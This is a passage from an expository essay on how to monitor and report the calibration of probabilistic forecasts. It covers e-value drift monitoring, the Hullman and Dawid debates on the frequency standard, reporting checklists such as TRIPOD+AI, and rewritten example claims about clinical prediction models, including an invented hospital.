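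Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, explain that the usual tests are valid only if the analyst fixes the evaluation period in advance. They propose e-values instead. An e-value is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so large values are evidence against that hypothesis.

An e-value works like the winnings from a fair bet. Suppose a forecaster issues 90% intervals, and an analyst suspects that they cover only 80% of outcomes. The analyst starts with one unit and multiplies it by 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89 whenever an outcome falls inside the interval, and by 0.2/0.1 = 2 whenever it falls outside. If the true coverage is 90%, the average factor is 0.9 × (0.8/0.9) + 0.1 × 2 = 1, so the bet is fair. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the running product ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. An alarm set at 20 therefore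 has at most a 5% chance of ever going off if the coverage really is 90%, however often the analyst looks.

The time to an alarm depends on the alternative the analyst chose. Dividing the logarithm of 20 by the average growth per forecast gives these approximate numbers of forecasts:

| True coverage | Bet on 80% | Bet on 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70 | 85 |
| 85% | 780 | 245 |

An analyst who doesn't know which fault to expect can split the initial stake between both bets and add the results, because an average of e-values is also an e-value.

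An e-value that tests for exact calibration will eventually raise an alarm over a trivial miscalibration. To allow a two-point shortfall in coverage, the analyst can calculate the e-value's factors from 88% instead of 90%. Detecting an interval with 80% coverage then takes about 115 forecasts instead of 70.

A long period of good forecasts also delays the alarm, because it makes the running product very small. If coverage falls to 80% after a year of calibrated daily forecasts, the bet on 80% then takes about 370 days to reach 20. Dividing the stake among twelve bets that start in successive months shortens this to about 125 days if a new bet starts when the coverage falls. The 5% limit on false alarms still applies.

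Valentin tested an e-value monitor on a simulated robot whose position estimates ignored a slow drift in its movement. The monitor raised an alarm in 9 of 20 runs of 500 steps when the drift was twice its baseline size, in 3 of 20 at the baseline, and in none at half the baseline. Even with the largest drift, 11 of the 20 runs ended without an alarm, so the absence of an alarm does not show that a model is within its tolerance. Showing that still requires an equivalence test.

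The e-value in this example doesn't need independent outcomes, but it does assume that each interval has the right coverage given everything that happened before it. It can therefore raise an alarm when misses cluster, even if the overall coverage is correct. Forecasts for several steps ahead need a higher limit because their errors overlap. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) gives the limit as 2.718 × log(k)/α for forecasts k steps ahead. For daily forecasts of the weather seven days ahead, the limit is about 106 instead of 20.

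An alarm doesn't identify the fault, so the analyst has to examine the period in which the e-value rose, find out whether the patients, the measurements or the outcomes changed, and then choose an update. If outcomes take a year to arrive, even continuous monitoring finds drift a year late. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI systems after deployment, reports that missing inputs and delayed data often increased before calibration deteriorated. A hospital can monitor both without waiting for outcomes. An increase in either is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the forecasts have become wrong.

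## How to state calibration in writing

In July 2024, Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who studies how people use uncertain predictions, described a disagreement over a sentence she had proposed for a paper she was drafting. The sentence said that no model fit to finite data can achieve perfect calibration. A colleague called it immoral. He thought it would mislead readers, because in theory it is easy to achieve a calibration error that vanishes, and that is enough. Hullman explains the word by noting that some theorists call a statement "morally correct" when it is not strictly true but is close enough to treat as true.

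Hullman argues for the sentence because people who call a model calibrated nearly always mean calibrated to some acceptable degree. If the writer says openly that nobody reaches the ideal, readers will ask what degree the writer means. The colleague argues that acceptable calibration is all anyone needs, so stressing the unattainable ideal distracts from it. Hullman concedes that readers may reject the best available method because of a limitation in the data that would affect any other method too. In the hospital example, staff who dropped a good model for this reason and went back to monitoring everyone would lose 0.20 cost units per patient, while staff who kept a model with errors of up to two points near the threshold would lose at most 0.02.

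The colleague's sentence can mislead too because, as one of Hullman's readers pointed out, "vanishing" describes the error in the limit, not at the sample size one has. Neither this sentence nor the impossibility sentence gives the size of the error. With ten-bin histogram binning, a typical error is about three percentage points with 1,000 cases and one point with 10,000. A writer who gives those numbers conveys what is useful in both sentences. If the impossibility sentence stays, "can guarantee" is more accurate than "can achieve", since a model can be exactly calibrated by luck.

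Another reader, who had worked with engineering models, thought that both sides were worrying about the wrong error. The serious failures in these models came when a plant reached conditions nobody had explored, or when the modellers did not anticipate an inevitable change. The modellers had already dealt with the problems outsiders expected, such as an inaccurate flowmeter. EuroSCORE's record supports this reader. Hullman replied that the two errors are connected. A modeller who corrects for changed conditions often has far fewer new cases than the original model was fit to, so sampling error becomes important again.

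### Whether frequency is the right standard

A third reader rejected the idea of judging forecasts by long-run frequency. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on each of 100 days and it rains on 70 of them. The reader doubted that this is a fault, because a weather model is meant to help people decide about crops, building work and reservoirs. Rain also has no permanent frequency, since the climate changes. The bolts in a shop today have a definite distribution of breaking strengths, but a bank's future customer balances do not, because inflation will raise them and the bank may merge with another.

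The objection holds for the future but not for the record. If the forecasts were calibrated and the days independent, there would be only about a 1% chance of 70 or fewer wet days. The gap also matters for decisions. A builder who saves money by stopping work when the chance of rain is above 75% would have stopped on all 100 days, although working through them would have cost less.

Checking the record requires only a forecast and an outcome for each day, even if the climate changes. As Dawid writes in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), calibration "does not require a background of repeated trials under constant conditions".

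Dawid's main result concerns forecasters who are coherent, meaning that their probabilities obey the rules of probability, and who learn each outcome before making the next forecast. Given everything such a forecaster knows today, the expected gap between tomorrow's outcome (0 or 1) and tomorrow's forecast is zero. The forecaster must therefore be certain that the average gap will shrink to zero over a long enough run of days. This holds for all days with a forecast near 30%, and for any other selection of days that doesn't depend on their outcomes, so the forecaster must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) show in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that forecasters who don't learn each outcome before the next forecast can expect to be calibrated only under further conditions.

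Dawid considers this certainty a problem for the theory, because no realistic forecaster is so confident. Even if 80% of temperatures turn out higher than the forecaster's medians, a coherent forecaster must dismiss the possibility that they are miscalibrated. Dawid advises forecasters to treat their own probabilities like the output of a statistical system for medical diagnosis, which people use tentatively and recalibrate or replace when it clearly conflicts with reality. However, a forecaster who does this is no longer coherent.

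Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that no coherent forecaster is calibrated in every possible world. For any such forecaster, there is a possible world in which the chance of rain always differs from the forecast, for example 80% whenever the forecast is 30%. So the claim "the model is Bayesian and therefore calibrated" is unsound, because calibration depends on whether the model's assumptions hold, which only outcomes can show.

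Critics of the frequency standard have had trouble replacing it. *The calibration question* (1984) argues that long-run frequency has no bearing on the probability of any single event, and redefines calibration as a property of a person's whole body of opinion. Every coherent person is then well calibrated. But Joseph Kadane, in a comment published with Dawid's paper, describes someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on even-numbered ones. That person is coherent, and so counts as well calibrated under the new definition, however bad the forecasts are.

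Daniel Lakeland raised a subtler objection in a comment on a later post by Hullman. Suppose an astronomer says there is a 90% chance that between 40% and 50% of the photons from a galaxy will land in one part of a detector. Lakeland accepts that someone can check the 40–50% range against later photons, but argues that the 90% is only a degree of belief, so nobody can observe whether it is calibrated. That is true of a single statement. But Dawid's theorem allows the event to change between forecasts, so an astronomer who makes such statements about 500 galaxies can count how often the observed share of photons falls within the stated range.

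A calibration claim has to name the cases and period it covers, because forecasts can pass a check on all cases and fail on some of them. Dawid describes a forecaster who uses little more than the share of wet days so far. These forecasts settle near the overall frequency, say 30%, and pass an ordinary calibration check. But if wet days tend to follow wet days, the same forecasts fail when checked only on days after rain.

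### What a calibration claim must contain

Hullman argues that deciding which facts to present is a value judgement. One of her readers, who helps run ethics reviews of AI models at a company, replied that teams often prefer to submit only the test data they consider relevant. A fixed list of facts to report leaves the writer less room to choose. Here are seven things that a calibration claim should contain, compared with two sets of medical guidance.

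*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a checklist of 27 items for reporting prediction models. It sets a minimum for reporting and is not a tool for judging quality; *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) serves that purpose. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster and co-authors, 2025) reviews 32 measures. It lists as essential a calibration plot, the C-statistic, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the forecasts for patients with and without the event. The details in the last column come from the 2024 preprint.

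| What to state | TRIPOD+AI | Van Calster and co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of calibration (one of the four levels, or coverage) | Not requested by name | Four levels explained, with a plot to check the moderate one |
| Population and period | Setting, centres, eligibility and dates | Left to the TRIPOD checklists |
| Number of cases and events | Both, with a justification of the sample size | Emphasis on an adequate sample |
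| Measure and its settings | Measures and plots, with reasons, but not settings such as the number of bins | Warning that ECE depends on the grouping and the ICI on the smoothing |
| Confidence interval | Yes | Yes |
| Tolerance and the reason for it | No | No |
| Whether the tolerance was fixed beforehand | Only where to find the study protocol, or that there is none | Only a call to publish protocols in advance |

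A paper can therefore follow both and still leave readers to guess how much error its authors would have accepted. The nearest substitute is the decision threshold. Van Calster and co-authors say it should rest on medical reasons, and clinicians from several countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40% for ADNEX, a model of ovarian tumours. A threshold shows where errors matter, but not how large an error is acceptable. A guideline for orthopaedics, *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)* (2026), goes a little further by asking authors to justify their measures by the clinical implications of different errors. It gives the Brier score as an example of a calibration measure, but that score also depends on how well the forecasts distinguish patients who have the outcome from those who don't.

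Writers should also state the direction of an error in words. The supplement to the 2024 preprint calls forecasts too extreme when the slope is above 1, which contradicts the main text and the usual meaning. A reader is less likely to misunderstand "the forecasts were too extreme (slope 0.72)" than the number alone.

Riley and colleagues recommend a square calibration plot with undistorted axes, a smoothed curve with its confidence interval, and the distribution of the forecasts underneath. They warn against showing only grouped points, because researchers can change the number of groups to hide errors.

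### Six sentences rewritten

"The model is well calibrated" is the most common claim and the least informative. For the heart-attack model that Riley and colleagues tested, a better version would be:

> Among 38,642 trial patients with a heart attack, 2,716 died within 30 days. The forecasts differed from a smoothed calibration curve by 1.7 percentage points on average. Forecasts between 5% and 10%, where treatment decisions are more likely to change, were accurate, but those above 30% were 5 to 30 points too high.

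The original statement did not show who the patients were or where the errors lay. Ten grouped points would not have shown the errors either, because nine of the groups had forecasts below 20% and the tenth averaged about 40%. The statement should also give the researchers' tolerance, or say that they did not set one. The intervals are also worth checking for plausibility. The paper gives an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.01 with a 95% interval from 1.01 to 1.02, but with 2,716 deaths the interval should run from about 0.98 to 1.05.

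"The test found no miscalibration" often means that the sample was small. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a forecast of 30% and 33 of them have the event. A significance test gives a p-value of about 0.5, so the sentence is true. This version tells the reader more:

> Of the 100 patients with a forecast of 30%, 33 had the event, a gap of 3 percentage points (90% confidence interval −5 to 11). Our tolerance was 2 points, so we do not have enough data to say whether the model meets it.

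The original hid that the forecast could be 11 points too low.

"ECE was 0.02" could describe ADNEX after Van Calster and co-authors recalibrated it. They report an ECE of 0.017 with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.050, so the estimate lies outside its own interval. The likely reason is that each bootstrap sample adds more chance variation to the gaps, which raises the binned ECE. Their calibration plot uses ten equal groups, and the ECE presumably does too. In that case, one could write:

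> After recalibration, the binned ECE with ten equal groups was 0.017 in 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. A perfectly calibrated model would average nearly 0.03 in a sample of this size. We recalibrated the model on the same women, so this figure does not show how well calibrated the model will be for others.

The original left out the number of groups, the contribution of chance and the reuse of the data. The reuse matters because, as Hullman notes in *Calibration “resolves” epistemic uncertainty* (2024), recalibration methods are designed to achieve calibration on the same held-out data used to learn the correction.

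"The intervals are guaranteed to cover 90% of outcomes" leaves out that the guarantee is an average over samples. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, write "specified average coverage" instead. The number of cases used to set the intervals belongs in the claim too, because it governs how much the coverage varies from sample to sample, as *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) explains. With 100 such cases, one could write:

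> We set the width of the intervals from 100 earlier cases. If new cases come from the same population, intervals set this way cover at least 90% of outcomes on average over samples of 100 cases. In 95% of such samples, the true coverage is between 84% and 95%.

"EuroSCORE is a validated model" hides the place and date of the check. Collins and colleagues write "evaluation" instead of "validation", partly because no check settles the matter for good. A more useful sentence is:

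> In Great Britain and Ireland in 2011, EuroSCORE forecast an average mortality of 7.6% after heart surgery, but 2.8% of patients died.

"The forecasts are calibrated, so doctors can act on them" combines two claims. Van Calster and co-authors object to concluding from good statistical performance that a model can support decisions about surgery. The opposite conclusion would also be wrong. Before recalibration, ADNEX underestimated the risk of cancer, yet its net benefit was better than that of giving every woman advanced surgery:

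> At a threshold of 10%, the model's net benefit in these 894 women was 0.443, compared with 0.428 for giving all of them advanced surgery. The difference is equivalent to about 14 more true positives per 1,000 women.

Recalibration raised the figure only to 0.444. The original also relied on an unstated assumption that the doctor knows nothing about the case beyond the forecast. As Hullman explains, treating a calibrated forecast as correct is the best policy for someone with no other information about the case. A doctor who has examined the patient usually has other information, and may do better by combining it with the forecast.

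### A short version and a full one

The amount of detail depends on the reader, but the short version must not sound more favourable than the full one. Both examples use the invented hospital that checked forecasts between 5% and 20% in 8,000 patients, with dates added. Patients and their families could read this:

> This model estimates the chance of a complication after an operation. We compared its estimates with what happened to 8,000 of our patients in 2024 and 2025. For patients without diabetes, the estimates were accurate enough to help us decide who needs extra monitoring. For patients with diabetes and a higher estimated risk, the estimates were too low. The model predicted complications in 15 of every 100 of these patients, but 21 of every 100 had one. We have too few patients with diabetes and a lower estimated risk to tell whether their estimates are accurate enough. For now,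 we give all patients with diabetes extra monitoring.

The public version gives counts out of 100 and describes groups, so it does not suggest that the model has measured anyone's personal risk. It omits the confidence intervals but keeps the failure and the uncertain result, because both change what happens to patients. A paper or an internal report needs the rest:

> We assessed moderate calibration in all patients who had an operation at this hospital between January 2024 and December 2025 and had a forecast between 5% and 20% (8,000 patients, 965 with a complication). We used none of them to fit the model. We set a tolerance of two percentage points in either direction because errors of that size near the 10% threshold for monitoring would reduce the model's expected benefit by at most a tenth, if a missed complication is nine times as harmful as unnecessary monitoring. We registered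 the tolerance, the groups and the analysis in December 2023. We compared the average forecast with the observed frequency in four groups, defined by diabetes and by a forecast below or above 10%, and report each gap as observed minus forecast, with a 90% confidence interval. Without diabetes, the gaps were 0.5 points (−0.2 to 1.2) at lower risk and 0.4 points (−0.8 to 1.6) at higher risk, and both groups passed. With diabetes, the gap was 0.5 points (−1.4 to 2.4) at lower risk, which is inconclusive, and 6.0 points (3.8 to 8.2) at higher risk, which fails. Errors in opposite directions within a group could cancel, so we also provide a smoothed calibration plot.

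### When to say that perfect calibration is impossible

Stating that finite data cannot guarantee perfect calibration helps readers who would otherwise expect it. A buyer who asks for a "perfectly calibrated" model needs to know that no supplier can guarantee one and that the contract should state a tolerance instead. The statement also helps readers who mistake a slope of exactly 1.000 on the fitting sample for an achievement. In a paper about guarantees, it explains why the theorems have margins.

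A claim about calibration should include a definition and a number. When Van Calster and colleagues call perfect calibration utopic, they specify that they mean strong calibration. For moderate calibration, a writer could say: "No method can guarantee exact calibration from a limited number of cases. For patients without diabetes whose forecast is below 10%, the average forecast is probably within 1.2 percentage points of the true frequency."

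Writers should leave out a general caveat about calibration when it wouldn't affect what the reader does. For example, a caveat that applies equally to every model a hospital might have used doesn't help a patient decide about an operation. If conditions have changed since the model's calibration was last checked, the date of that check is more useful.

"No model is perfectly calibrated" is also a poor excuse for a failed check. It is true of the hospital's model, but it would suggest that nothing can be done about the six-point error for higher-risk patients with diabetes.
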